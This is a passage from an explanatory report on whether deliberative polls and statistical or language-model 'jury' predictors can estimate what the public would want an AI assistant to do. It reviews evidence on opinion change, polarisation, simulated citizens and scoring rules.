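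On refugees, both parties moved in the same direction rather than meeting in the middle. Republican support for accepting fewer refugees fell from 65% to 34%, while Democratic opposition to the idea rose from 58% to 75%. The gap between the parties' averages shrank from 3.8 points to 2.3 because Republicans moved further. On the minimum wage, mainly Democrats moved, and their support fell from 82% to 59%. The Republican figures come from about 120 people, so sampling alone would typically put a percentage off by four or five points. The 31-point fall is far outside that range, but many of the smaller party differences are not.

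Participants who had started at 0 or 10 became more moderate on all 26 polarised proposals. Some of that shift is automatic, since a person at the end of a scale can only stay put or move inward. But this is also true of the control group, and the participants moved significantly more than the control group on every proposal.

Two later polls under the same name focused on single subjects. In 2021, 962 people discussed climate and energy online in 104 small groups. Their average answers changed significantly on 66 of 72 questions, nearly always towards doing more about climate change, although Democrats also became more supportive of new nuclear plants. In 2022, 582 people discussed democratic reforms such as ranked-choice voting.

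Hewitt and colleagues pooled 65 proposals from these three polls and a fourth on chatbots, and found that the average gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank by 0.31 points on the ten-point scale. The 1.4-point narrowing on the refugee question is therefore unusual. The pooled figure may be low partly because more than half of the proposals concern chatbots, on which the parties probably disagreed less before deliberating.

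### Who controls the briefing

An organiser who wanted a particular result could leave out a good argument or pick a weak expert to defend one side. In Dallas, policy experts from both parties prepared and checked the briefing. Afterwards, more than 90% of participants strongly disagreed that their moderator had tried to influence the group. That is reassuring about the moderators, but participants couldn't tell if a good argument had been left out.

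The direction of the changes is better evidence. *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (Fishkin, Bolotnyy et al., 2024) scored the 26 polarised proposals from most liberal to most conservative. Participants moved left on immigration, health care, the environment and foreign policy, and right on the economy. An organiser with a consistent political slant would probably not have produced that pattern, but the briefing on any one subject could still have been slanted.

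A developer could test for this by having one team sympathetic to the landlord and another sympathetic to the tenant each write a briefing on the eviction notice, then randomly assigning each group one of the two briefings. The difference between the groups' approval rates would measure how much approval depends on who wrote the briefing. If AI systems drafted the briefings, as Leike suggests, the second one would cost very little.

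### A year later

By July 2020, ten months after deliberating in Dallas, the participants had moved much of the way back towards their original policy views. When the follow-up study compared them with the control group, the deliberation seemed to have had no long-term effect on those views.

Fishkin and colleagues reply that it doesn't matter for a consultation if participants later revert to their earlier views, because its purpose is to learn what people think while the arguments are fresh in their minds. Afterwards, people forget the details and go back to their usual friends and news sources. This is a reasonable defence of asking a jury once and recording its answer, but a predictor trained on such answers forecasts opinions that the jurors may no longer hold a year later.

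The weekend seems to have had a more lasting effect on how people voted. In October 2020, Joe Biden led Donald Trump by 28.2 percentage points among the participants and by 3.8 points in the control group. Fishkin and colleagues attribute the difference to political engagement, since participants followed the campaign more closely and were more likely to think their own opinions were worth hearing. To check whether the two groups had differed from the start, they fitted a model of voting to the control group and applied it to the participants' original characteristics. The model predicted most participants' votes well, but underestimated support for Biden among those who had started slightly left of centre.

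Such a large difference after one weekend is surprising, and the participants' willingness to travel may explain part of it. If the effect on engagement is real, a simulated jury would not produce it, because no one meets to deliberate.

### Polls about AI

Companies and universities have used the method on questions about AI. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports on a poll about chatbots that Stanford's lab ran with Meta in 2023. The 1,529 participants were asked 44 questions, according to *Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026). The topics included how human a chatbot should seem, whether it should offer its own perspectives, which sources it should rely on, and whether it should treat every user alike or adapt to each one. The last question also applies to the landlord's assistant, which could have one default for everyone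 or learn which landlords want to hear about a tenant's holiday.

These discussions took place online, moderated by software that gave each speaker up to 45 seconds before moving to the next person in the queue. The group voted on when to change topics. This costs much less than bringing people to Dallas for a weekend, because it requires no hotels, flights or human moderators. An earlier Meta poll, on safety in virtual reality, used the same software with 6,342 people in 32 countries and 19 languages. A developer could use it for juries in several countries, although people would deliberate only with others who share their language.

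Later polls have turned to AI agents, which act on a user's behalf as the landlord's assistant does. Participants in Meta's second forum on generative AI considered how agents should interact with users and offer "proactive, personalized experiences", according to Stanford CDDRL's *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In*. In November 2025, 503 people in India and the United States discussed how AI agents should be used. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) describes this forum as a collaboration with Stanford, Microsoft, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Cohere. Alice Siu of the Stanford lab said more companies would join another forum in 2026, according to the Freeman Spogli Institute.

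Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes an October 2025 poll about a Colorado law on algorithms that make decisions about people. The poll had 202 participants from across the country and 52 from Colorado. With 52 people, a result near 50% is typically off by about seven points, so the poll could reveal only large differences between Colorado and the rest of the country.

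All of these polls ask about general policies. An answer to "Should an agent be proactive?" doesn't settle whether this assistant should question this notice, and neither does a rule such as "avoid bad surprises". A developer who wanted training data for a jury predictor could keep the recruitment, the software and the expert sessions, and replace the policy questions with cases. The companies that help run the forums also sell the products under discussion, so independent checking of the briefing matters more than it did in Dallas.

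### What changes people's minds

Participants in a deliberative poll read a briefing, talk to strangers, question experts, and know weeks beforehand that they will do all this. If the briefing alone produced the change in their opinions, an AI developer could send people a document and skip the meeting.

*Disaggregating deliberation's effects* (Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues, 2010) separated the effect of the formal discussions from the effects of the rest of the event. Participants from in and around New Haven, Connecticut, considered two local issues, whether to expand the airport and whether towns should share tax revenue. Half discussed revenue sharing first, and the other half discussed the airport first. Midway through, everyone had the briefing and knew about the event, but each half had discussed only one issue, so each could serve as a control group for the other.

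Discussion only slightly changed views about the airport, already a well-known controversy, but it had a much larger effect on views about revenue sharing, which few people had thought about. J-PAL's *Disaggregating the Effects of Deliberation on Policy Attitudes in the United States* reports only 133 participants, so the result needs support from other evidence. If it holds generally, discussion should have a large effect on views about AI behaviour, because hardly anyone has a settled opinion on questions such as whether an email assistant should remark on the timing of an eviction.

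A much larger experiment took place in Tanzania after the country discovered natural gas. In *Deliberative Democracy and the Resource Curse*, Sandefur, Birdsall and colleagues (2020) surveyed a nationally representative sample of 2,001 adults. They picked 702 of them at random to watch a balanced half-hour video about what to do with the gas. They then invited a random 401 of those 702 to a two-day deliberation in Dar es Salaam, and 370 came. Some weeks later, they surveyed 93% of the original sample again by phone.

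The table gives the change in each group compared with people who received neither treatment, in standard deviations:

| Outcome | Video only | Video and deliberation |
|---|---|---|
| Support for exporting gas | −0.02 | +0.27 |
| Support for saving the revenue | +0.01 | −0.04 |
| Support for paying it out to citizens in cash | −0.01 | −0.29 |
| Support for transparency and oversight | +0.02 | +0.14 |
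| Score on a quiz about the gas discovery | +0.13 | +0.33 |

People who only saw the video learned something but did not change their opinions. Those who also deliberated learned more and changed their views on several questions. If opinions follow a bell curve, a shift of 0.29 standard deviations would turn an even split on cash payments into a majority of about 61 to 39 against them.

This is stronger causal evidence than America in One Room provides. The researchers compared everyone they had invited, including the 31 who didn't attend, with everyone they hadn't, so people's willingness to attend can't explain the difference. The experiment does not show which part of the two days mattered, because the people who talked in small groups also questioned experts. A developer deciding whether to drop the expert sessions to save money would need another experiment in which some groups talk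 without questioning experts.

Goyal and colleagues' *Beyond Polarization* looks at which people change their minds. Suppose four jurors rate the eviction notice 1, 3, 7 and 9 before discussion. Afterwards they might rate it 3, 4, 6 and 7, so that everyone has moved towards the middle but their order is unchanged. Or they might rate it 4, 3, 7 and 6. The group has the same set of ratings, but the first two jurors have swapped places in the order, and so have the last two. You would expect the second pattern if people had responded to particular arguments, whereas simple conformity would tend to produce the first.

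To measure this, Goyal and colleagues use Kendall's rank correlation. When there are no ties, it is

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D}$$

where $C$ is the number of pairs of people who stay in the same order and $D$ is the number who swap. In the first case all six pairs keep their order and $\tau = 1$. In the second, four keep it and two swap, so $\tau = 0.33$.

In Meta's 2022 and 2023 forums, participants reshuffled more than the control groups did on 97% and 93% of the questions, respectively. The spread of their opinions grew on some questions and shrank on others. In the control groups, which only answered the survey twice, opinions consistently converged. Without a control group, researchers could therefore easily mistake the effect of being asked twice for growing agreement. Reshuffling is also ambiguous, because people who became confused and answered more erratically would change places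 too.

To see whether reasons played a part, the researchers used a language model to code 6,232 statements from a 2021 online poll of 617 people, most of them students. When a group's members voiced more support for a proposal, the group's opinion tended to move towards it, even among members who had said nothing on the subject. This link was stronger in groups whose members justified what they said, but introducing new points did not strengthen it. The researchers did not assign arguments at random, so the groups that gave more justifications may have differed in other ways. Still, given this finding, moderators could easily try asking "why?" more often.

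### Group polarisation

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein predicted that discussion makes a group more extreme in the direction it already leans. This could happen because most of the arguments members hear will favour the eviction notice if most of them already do, and because people who want the others' approval adjust their stated views to fit in. The mock juries that Sunstein studied with Kahneman and Schkade moved further in the direction they already leaned when they rated severity on a bounded scale.

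Fishkin and colleagues answer that a deliberative poll is designed to block both mechanisms. The briefing and the experts supply arguments that a one-sided group would lack, and private ballots give participants less reason to conform. Elsewhere the evidence is mixed. Goyal and colleagues cite a review of eighty papers on deliberation and polarisation, which found that polarisation increased about as often as it decreased. The parties' convergence in Dallas doesn't settle the matter either, because it was between Democrats and Republicans across the whole event, while Sunstein's prediction is about each small group.

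Luskin, Sood and colleagues (2022), in *Deliberative Distortions?*, tested the prediction group by group. They used 21 deliberative polls, which gave them 2,601 combinations of one group and one issue. With opinions on a scale from 0 to 1, let $\bar{A}_1$ and $\bar{A}_2$ be a group's average before and after discussion. Its polarisation is

$$P = (\bar{A}_2 - \bar{A}_1) \times S$$

where $S$ is 1 if the group started above 0.5 and −1 if it started below. A group that goes from 0.60 to 0.70 has polarised by 0.10, and one that goes from 0.60 to 0.55 has a score of −0.05, meaning that it became more moderate. Over all the combinations there was a faint tendency towards moderation. Members of the same group also grew slightly more alike, but only slightly.

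That last result suggests a low $\rho$, the correlation between votes within a group. In Tanzania, Sandefur and colleagues detected no differences between the final opinions of 25 deliberating groups beyond what chance would produce. Well-run groups may therefore have a $\rho$ below the 0.1 assumed in the examples above.

### Whether higher-status members prevail

A landlord who is used to speaking in meetings may persuade a tenant who isn't, regardless of who has the better argument. On the first day of the 2021 student poll, participants talked for an average of three and a half minutes, but some never spoke and one talked for nearly 18 minutes. In São Tomé and Príncipe, where citizens discussed how to use oil money, researchers found that the people leading the groups largely determined the results, so a predictor trained on such discussions would learn the leaders' views.

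Luskin and colleagues measure domination in nearly the same way as polarisation:

$$D = (\bar{A}_2 - \bar{A}_1) \times R$$

Here $R$ is 1 if the group's advantaged members started above the group's average and −1 if they started below it. The advantaged members are men, people with more education or people with higher incomes, depending on the test. Suppose a group starts at 0.60 on the eviction notice, its better-educated members start at 0.50, and the group ends at 0.55. The group has become more moderate and has also moved towards its better-educated members. Across the 21 polls, groups on average moved very slightly away from the advantaged members' initial opinions.

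This rules out a strong, regular bias towards the views of privileged members in such polls. It can't show that status never mattered, because a group won over by a confident professor can cancel out another that reacted against one. Movement towards the views of better-educated members also isn't necessarily a distortion, since they may know something relevant, such as how much notice the law requires.

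The organisers of the Tanzanian experiment assigned people and facilitators to groups at random, which allows a different check on whether some participants dominated. If men, richer people or educated people did, participants should have ended up closer to the views of the men, richer people or educated people in their own group. Sandefur and colleagues found no significant effect of this kind. Facilitators' own opinions also made almost no difference, and that estimate is precise, but the estimates for fellow participants are much rougher. On cash payments, being in a group that started one unit more favourable made participants an estimated 0.14 units more favourable afterwards, with a 95% range from −0.30 to 0.57. That range includes effects large enough to worry a developer.

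So the risk depends on the format. The safeguards in these polls are easy to copy: facilitators who keep quiet about their opinions, a limit on speaking turns, and private ballots. A developer who also records who spoke and for how long can check later whether the verdicts lean toward the views of the jurors who spoke most. Outside replication would help too, because Fishkin, who devised the method and holds its trademark, co-authored the studies of Dallas, New Haven and Tanzania as well as *Deliberative Distortions?*.

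### Whether the new opinions are better

None of these results shows that people's second answers are better than their first. Luskin and colleagues make the difficulty explicit. They imagine the opinion $A^*$ that a person would hold with unlimited information and unlimited time to reflect, and define the appropriateness of the person's actual opinion $A$ as

$$1 - |A - A^*|$$

Suppose a juror's approval of the eviction notice falls from 0.6 to 0.4 during the discussion. Appropriateness has risen from 0.7 to 0.9 if $A^*$ is 0.3, but fallen from 0.8 to 0.6 if $A^*$ is 0.8. Nobody can observe $A^*$, so we can't tell from the survey data whether appropriateness rose or fell.

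Sandefur and colleagues consider two ways around this. One is to compare the new opinions with answers that experts regard as correct. In Tanzania, deliberation moved people towards standard economic advice on exporting the gas and on independent oversight, but did not change their strong preference for spending the money quickly. The researchers also surveyed 124 officials, academics and other members of the Tanzanian elite. On three of eight questions, the elite respondents leaned the opposite way from the citizens. Some of them worked for the government that the proposed oversight would have constrained, so it isn't obvious that their opinions should be used to judge the citizens' opinions. Experts are even less help with the eviction notice, because the disagreement there is not mainly about facts.

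The other way is to judge the process. People who know more, have heard the best case for each side and are not just deferring to a confident neighbour are in a better position to decide, even if nobody can grade the decision. The evidence on process is fairly good for polls that follow the full procedure. Participants in Tanzania learned more than people who only watched the video, and researchers who looked for domination and polarisation mostly didn't find them. This evidence doesn't cover a panel that reads two paragraphs on a screen and clicks a button, which a developer under pressure to cut costs might end up running.

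The size of the change in jurors' opinions matters for the predictor whether or not it is an improvement. The developer should train on the private answers jurors give at the end and keep the ones they gave at the start. If someone later finds that a briefing was misleading, the developer should first send a new jury the cases in which opinion moved most.

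## Building a model that predicts the verdict

When a panel finishes, the developer has a description of the case, every juror's private answers from before and after the discussion, and a recording of what people said. The developer can use this data to build a predictor in two main ways. One is to train a model to forecast how each juror would vote after deliberating, then count the forecast votes. The other is to have language models play the jurors, discuss the new case, and vote. Forecasting individual opinions has a fairly good record going back to 2022. Simulated discussions have so far done badly in comparisons with real people.

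### Jury learning

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) developed the vote-counting approach for software that detects toxic comments online. Developers of such software usually ask several people to label each comment and keep only the majority's label, which removes the minority's opinion before training. In the paper's dataset, 17,280 people rated 107,620 social media comments from 0 (not toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic), with five ratings per comment. People who rated the same comment disagreed 36% of the time about whether it was toxic at all.

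The method keeps every rater separate until the end:

1. Train a model of every rater. A neural network receives the comment's text, the groups the rater belongs to (such as women or conservatives) and the rater's identity, and learns to predict the rating that this person would give. Film recommendation works similarly, except that a film usually has some ratings already and these comments have none.
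2. Choose the composition of the jury, such as six women and six men.
3. Fill the twelve seats by drawing matching raters at random. Predict each one's rating of the new comment and take the average.
4. Repeat the draw many times with the same composition.
5. Use the median of the juries' averages as the verdict.

Taking the median across the sampled juries limits the damage when the model is badly wrong about a few raters, because those errors affect only the juries that include them. It doesn't help if the model makes the same mistake about most people. Sampling repeatedly also measures how much the verdict varies with who is drawn. If 85% of the sampled juries call a comment toxic, a real jury with the same composition might still have decided that it wasn't.

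An ordinary model, which makes one prediction per comment for everybody, missed individual ratings by 0.90 points on average. Adding the raters' groups reduced the error to 0.81, and also adding their identities reduced it to 0.61. Knowing the person therefore helped about twice as much as knowing the demographics, which fits the evidence that demographic quotas capture opinions poorly. The ordinary model's error was also much higher for Black raters (1.12) than for Asian raters (0.83). Jury learning reduced these errors to 0.65 for Black raters and 0.62 for Asian raters.

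To test the model on whole juries, Gordon and colleagues took 550 sets of ten people, where everyone in a set had rated the same comment. They averaged the model's predictions for each set and compared that with the average of the real ratings. The typical error was 0.27 points, compared with 0.41 for the ordinary model.

This is a good result, but it doesn't include the noise from drawing different jurors, because the model predicted the same ten people who had supplied the ratings. The individual errors also only partly cancelled out. If they had been independent, unbiased and roughly bell-shaped, averaging ten of them would have reduced an error of 0.61 to about 0.19. The actual error of 0.27 implies a correlation of about 0.1 between the model's errors for different people on the same comment. With that correlation, even an unlimited number of modelled jurors would leave an error of about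 0.2, so a thousand simulated juries can nearly all agree and still be wrong.

The researchers also asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries for a hypothetical platform, and could analyse 16 of the designs. These juries had 2.9 times as many non-white members and 31.5 times as many non-binary members as the dataset would have supplied. Using these juries changed 14% of the classifications, so whoever chooses a jury's composition has power over its verdicts. In the sortition version of the idea, the lottery and its quotas would determine the composition. The software can also find the smallest change to a jury's composition that would reverse the verdict, which could help outsiders see how much the composition matters.

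These "jurors" rated comments alone and never met, so the model learned their immediate judgments, $q_i$ in the earlier notation, and not their answers after deliberation, $d_i(S)$. A developer could use the same method to train a network on the private votes that people cast after discussing cases like the eviction notice.

### Predicting people from what they write

Jury learning can use a person's identity only if that person has already rated other items. For anyone else, it relies on demographics. In 2022, Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind avoided this problem by asking people to write a short opinion first. British participants in small groups answered questions such as whether to lower speed limits, and a language model with 70 billion parameters wrote 16 statements that the group might accept. A reward model then used one person's written opinion to estimate how much that person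 would agree with a given statement.

The system combined these estimates with a formula from welfare economics. If $u_i$ is the predicted agreement of person $i$ in a group of $n$ people, a statement's score is

$$W_\alpha = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} u_i^{\,1-\alpha}\right)^{\frac{1}{1-\alpha}}$$

where $\alpha$ sets how much weight goes to the least satisfied people. (At $\alpha = 1$, the formula becomes the geometric mean.) Suppose three people's predicted agreement is 6, 6 and 2 for one statement, and 5, 4 and 4 for another. With $\alpha = 0$ the score is the ordinary average, and the first statement wins by 4.7 to 4.3. With a very large $\alpha$ only the lowest value counts, and the second statement wins by 4 to 2.

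Participants preferred the system's best statement to the best opinion written by another member of their group 65% of the time, and about 60% of the time on topics kept out of training. The researchers also secretly left some people's opinions out of the input. Those people agreed with the resulting statements about half a point less on a seven-point scale, though they rated the quality about the same. So the system was responding to the particular people in the group, not just producing pleasant text. Changing $\alpha$ made no reliable difference to how much real participants agreed. Choosing the statement with the highest average had already raised agreement among the strongest dissenters.

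DeepMind's next version was the Habermas Machine. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports tests of it with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. The system ranked the candidate statements by each person's predicted agreement, then used those rankings in a simulated ranked-choice election. The participants then ranked the leading statements themselves and criticised the winner, and the system wrote a revision.

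Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. The mediators had some training and a cash incentive but were not professionals. Opinions within the groups also moved closer together. In one set of groups, the share whose members all took the same side of the issue rose from 23% to 39%. Opinions did not converge in groups whose members only read and rated one another's opinions. The Sortition Foundation then recruited a panel of 200 people to match the British population, and the panel used the system to discuss nine questions. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country, for example, rose from 39% to 51%, while opinions on Brexit did not change.

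The part of the system that is useful for predicting jury verdicts is its model of each person's preferences. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), who developed the system, report in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* that the simulated election did more than any other part to win people's endorsement. They suggest letting participants see and correct the predictions about them, and asking a further question when the model is unsure. They also warn that predictions may be worse for people who write in non-standard English or have trouble putting their views into words. A juror who writes two hesitant sentences about being evicted could lose influence this way, even though her actual vote would have counted as much as anyone's.

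Flechtner (2026) makes a different objection in *The Deliberative Deficit*, which is that people may endorse a statement because the Habermas Machine has found wording that nobody minds, even if they have not considered one another's reasons. The participants never spoke to one another directly, and the British panel heard no experts. This matters less if the aim is only to predict agreement, which the system did fairly well. But it makes the system's success weak evidence that a model could predict what people would think after hearing witnesses and arguing with each other.

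### The case for simulating the discussion

In all of these systems, real people supplied the opinions or ratings behind each prediction. A simulated jury would also generate the discussion. This is appealing because verdicts depend on the arguments jurors hear, which a short case description may not contain. In the eviction case, a real juror might point out that the assistant could ask a one-line question. A simulated juror might raise the same point, whereas a model that forecasts votes would need to have learned from similar cases that it matters.

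A simulation could also try out several versions of a briefing in an emergency, when there is no time to convene real panels.

The developers of Polis, the online voting tool used in *Collective Constitutional AI*, were wary of letting models stand in for participants. *Opportunities and Risks of LLMs for Scalable Deliberation with Polis* (Small, Vendrov and colleagues, 2023) lists possible uses of language models in order of risk, from sorting comments by topic, the safest, to predicting votes, the riskiest. They call for "Intelligence Augmentation, Not Human Replacement", and consider continued human feedback vital to using the technology safely. Their concern is partly about democracy, so better predictions alone would not resolve it. It also raises the factual question of how closely the models resemble the people they would replace.

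### Simulated citizens and real surveys

A simulated jury has to start with roughly the right opinions. Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, a study led by researchers at KAIST, a South Korean university, checked this against two national surveys. They gave language models 640 fictional Korean identities, called personas, each with an age, sex, region, education and life story. Each persona chose between two positions on eight policy questions. Four of the questions show the range of results:

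| Position (and the alternative) | Real survey | GPT-6-sol, the main model | Range across six models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect the environment first (economic growth first) | 68% | 90% | 69–100% |
| Promote flexible work for parents (raise the cap on parental-leave benefits) | 61% | 100% | 80–100% |
| Support families with tax benefits (with cash) | 56% | 11% | 2–11% |
| Loosen income limits for housing loans (expand newlyweds' and parents' priority for homes) | 53% | 98% | 16–100% |

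On average across the eight questions, the six models missed the real percentages by 23 to 31 points. Always answering "50%" would have missed by only 9, because the public was fairly evenly divided on most of the questions.

The personas were no better at reproducing differences between groups. The researchers made 110 comparisons, such as whether women or men supported a policy more. GPT-6-sol's personas were right about the direction in 49, wrong in 51, and tied in 10. No other model was right in more than 51. Adding life stories didn't help either. GPT-6-sol's average error was 31 points with life stories, 30 with demographic details alone, and 41 with no persona.

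The models also made people in the same group too similar. The researchers gave GPT-6-sol some of the original survey questions, which ask for the top two of eight or nine options. Two personas of the same sex, age group, education and region picked the same pair 46 to 47% of the time, compared with 4 to 8% for two real people. A jury drawn from such personas would have little disagreement, even if its members came from different demographic groups.

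The problem also appears outside Korea. With American personas and English questions, GPT-6-sol missed the results of Pew surveys by 33 points on average. Flechtner reports that in 2025, Kreia Umbelino and Veri compared 54 language models with 526 people who had taken part in real deliberations. They measured how well each model's or person's reasons and policy choices fitted together with those of the human participants. People scored higher than the average model in 19 of 24 cases, though more than half of the individual models did about as well as people overall.

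In earlier, more encouraging work, Argyle and colleagues found in 2023 that models given demographic profiles could reproduce some overall survey results. That may still hold for familiar questions that divide people along well-known lines, such as voting. Hardly anyone has polled the public on whether an email assistant should comment on an eviction, so a model has much less data to draw on.

### Whether simulated jurors influence one another

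Jang and colleagues next put the personas into discussion groups of six, with three on each side of a question. Each member spoke once per round for three rounds and answered the question again in private after each one. The discussions appeared to work well. Members replied to one another politely, the number of distinct reasons each gave nearly doubled, and between 35 and 50% changed sides.

The researchers then ran the same groups again, but each member saw only its own earlier remarks. In five of the six models, the groups ended with almost the same split as before. For example, on whether to put the environment before growth, an average of 5.7 of GPT-6-sol's 6 personas ended up favouring the environment in both versions. Discussion made some difference on the question that had most divided GPT-6-sol's personas. But the personas mostly drifted towards the model's preferred answer whether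 or not anyone argued with them.

The starting split also mattered little. On six of the seven questions the researchers could test, groups that began unanimously in favour, unanimously against and evenly split ended close together. On five of the seven, the real public's opinion lay outside the range of the groups' final positions. But when the first-round instructions included a line stating which side each persona supported, nearly all of GPT-6-sol's personas kept their original view. A developer could therefore produce a lot of persuasion or almost none by changing one sentence in the instructions.

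Reading the transcripts would not reveal this. Two other AI models graded the discussions on a scale that political scientists use to assess parliamentary debate. On justification, respect and concern for the common good, the solitary speeches scored at least as high as the debates.

Flechtner compared 1,320 simulated discussions with real citizens' assemblies on the same twelve topics. Each simulation had five agents, and the study covered eleven configurations of leading models. It used the Deliberative Reason Index, which measures whether people who see the considerations alike also favour the same policies. For each pair of participants $i$ and $j$, let $\rho^C_{ij}$ be the correlation between their ratings of the considerations, and $\rho^P_{ij}$ the correlation between their rankings of the policies. The index is

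$$1 - 2 \times \text{average of } \left|\rho^C_{ij} - \rho^P_{ij}\right| \text{ over all pairs}$$

Two jurors score 1 if their ratings and their rankings both correlate at 0.8. If their rankings correlate at only 0.2, they score −0.2. Jurors who disagree in both their ratings and their rankings can still score well, so the index doesn't reward agreement as such.

Deliberation raised the index by about 0.10 in the human assemblies but by only 0.03 in the simulations, even when the instructions described good deliberation in detail. The index fell on some ethically contested topics, such as a policy on begging in Uppsala. The simulated groups also began with only a third of the human groups' diversity of opinion. People's opinions moved closer together during deliberation, while the models' moved slightly apart.

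In a small follow-up, Flechtner created personas from real participants' answers, which made the simulated groups more diverse than the human ones. Their discussions still did not improve the index. People had mostly adjusted their policy choices to fit considerations they shared, but the models' ratings of the considerations converged while their policy choices did not change. The result is tentative because it comes from only 60 discussions on three topics, but it suggests that giving the models more varied personas isn't enough.

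### The Shin-Kori test

Jang and colleagues compared a simulation with a real deliberation, South Korea's 2017 deliberative poll on whether to finish two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. The organisers had released the first survey's individual records. The researchers used these to build 498 agents for each of the six models, giving each agent a real respondent's age, sex, province, occupation and party. The agents answered the poll's question, read short summaries of both sides, answered again, and then discussed the question in 83 groups of six.

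The table gives the percentage who wanted construction to resume, among those who chose a side. The last column is for agents who saw only their own remarks.

| | First survey | After information | After discussion | After solitary remarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57.0 | 59.3 | 59.2 | – |
| GPT-6-sol | 47.0 | 41.0 | 44.2 | 45.8 |
| GPT-6-luna | 69.5 | 63.3 | 45.0 | 47.6 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 43.2 | 38.6 | 49.1 | 47.8 |
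| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 28.7 | 34.0 | 30.6 | 27.9 |
| Claude-Haiku-5.5 | 51.4 | 34.7 | 36.9 | 45.6 |
| Qwen-3.8-flash | 89.0 | 61.4 | 43.0 | 48.6 |

Throughout, the real panel favoured finishing the reactors, but all six simulations ended with a majority for halting construction and so would have predicted the wrong verdict. A developer who reused the panel's first survey as the prediction would have been off by about two points, compared with 10 to 29 points for the simulated discussions.

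Telling agents which side their real counterparts initially took brought the final figures closer, to between 43% and 54%. But this was mostly because the agents stayed on the side they were given, so the simulation largely repeated the survey.

Unlike the personas in the earlier experiment, the agents usually ordered groups correctly when the real respondents in those groups differed by more than five points at the start. They got 17 to 21 of 21 such comparisons right, depending on the model. Knowing people's party probably helped, since nuclear power was a partisan issue. However, their percentages for each group were still off by 10 to 32 points on average.

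Another experiment suggests why discussion had so little effect. The researchers gave each agent an argument against its current position and varied only the stated source. Among GPT-6-sol's agents, 93% switched sides when told the argument came from their own previous turn, 75% when given no source, 34% when told it came from an expert, and 18% when told it came from another participant. Agents in all six models discounted arguments attributed to a fellow participant, which is a serious defect in a simulated jury.

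The result of a past poll is normally easier to predict, because it may be in a model's training data. When the researchers asked directly, all six models correctly answered that the real panel had recommended resuming construction. The models didn't use this information in the simulation, and changing the plant's name brought none of them more than two points closer to the real result.

The comparison disadvantaged the models in other ways. The researchers turned off the models' step-by-step reasoning. The agents had a few lines of information for each side, while the real panel had study materials, experts, moderators and a three-day meeting. A better simulation may be possible, but richer discussion wouldn't fix the errors in the first survey, which were already large in most of the models before the discussion began.

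### Training on real deliberations

All these simulations used general-purpose models with written instructions. Flechtner describes the 2025 comparison of 54 such models as a baseline and not a ceiling, and there is good reason to expect training to help. Bakker and colleagues found that a model with 1.4 billion parameters, trained on their data, wrote statements people liked better than those from a model fifty times its size without that training. The Habermas Machine's developers found that its preference model did better than Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was larger and newer but had no special training for the task. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* attributes this mainly to the preference model's training on people's actual preferences.

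Some of the errors in the Korean study look easy to train away. If a model puts support at 98% when it is really 53%, a modest number of real answers would teach it to be less extreme. Teaching it how opinion changes with the details of a case is harder, because that requires many cases in which the details vary, such as whether the tenant has young children or the landlord is also short of money.

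The amount of data needed is uncertain. The jury-learning dataset contained about 538,000 ratings, far more than the 12,000 votes in the earlier budget example. But Bakker and colleagues collected training data from only 1,524 people, and their whole study cost about £46,000, because they started from a language model that could already interpret the questions. None of these projects trained on votes that people cast after talking to one another, so nobody has yet shown that the approach works for deliberated verdicts.

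Leike's plan was to fine-tune a model on recordings so that it imitates each participant's side of the conversation. The Korean results are a reason to train on the final votes instead. A model can produce an excellent debate that is almost unrelated to the simulated jurors' final positions, so imitating jurors' speech well doesn't guarantee that it will predict their votes. The recordings are still worth keeping because they could show, for instance, which arguments came up just before people changed their minds.

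Predicting final votes directly also captures most of the effect of discussion if that effect is similar from group to group, as it seems to be in well-run deliberative polls such as the one in Tanzania. A model trained on votes from many such groups would learn how discussion typically changes votes without generating any conversation.

The developer could ask everyone who serves on a jury to write a paragraph about how assistants should behave, as the participants in the DeepMind studies wrote their opinions. Let $x$ be a new case and $z_i$ be what the developer knows about person $i$, including that paragraph. The model estimates $f(x, z_i)$, the probability that this person would approve after deliberating. The predicted population approval rate is then

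$$\hat{p}(x) = \sum_i w_i \, f(x, z_i)$$

where the weights $w_i$ add up to 1 and make the group match the population.

The developer must then allow for the model being wrong in the same direction about every juror. Suppose it predicts 55% approval for the eviction notice. If that is exactly right, an independent panel of 101 people would approve 84% of the time. If such predictions are typically off by 10 points in either direction, the probability falls to about 67%. Counting the votes of simulated jurors would still give 84%, because it treats the model's predictions about each juror as correct.

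Simulated discussion might still have a smaller role, which Jang and colleagues suggest could be finding arguments for people to examine. Someone writing the briefing on the eviction notice could run a few simulated debates and look for points missing from the draft. A missed argument in a draft briefing does much less harm than a wrong verdict, but this use still needs its own tests because the researchers couldn't check whether real people would raise the same arguments as the models.

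### How to score a predictor

The previous examples scored a predictor by the squared difference between its forecast and the result, which statisticians call the Brier score. Let $q$ be the forecast probability that a jury approves, $\pi$ the true probability, and $y$ the result, 1 for approval and 0 otherwise. The expected score is

$$E\left[(q-y)^2\right] = (q-\pi)^2 + \pi(1-\pi)$$

A lower score is better. Only the first term depends on the forecast, and it is zero when $q = \pi$. This makes the score a proper scoring rule, meaning that it rewards honest probabilities. The share of verdicts guessed correctly is not a proper scoring rule, because a forecast of 51% scores the same as a forecast of 99%.

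The score penalises false confidence heavily. On the Korean housing question, 53% of people chose the loan option, but GPT-6-sol's personas put the share at 98%. As a forecast of one randomly chosen person's answer, 98% has an expected score of 0.45, while 50% scores 0.25.

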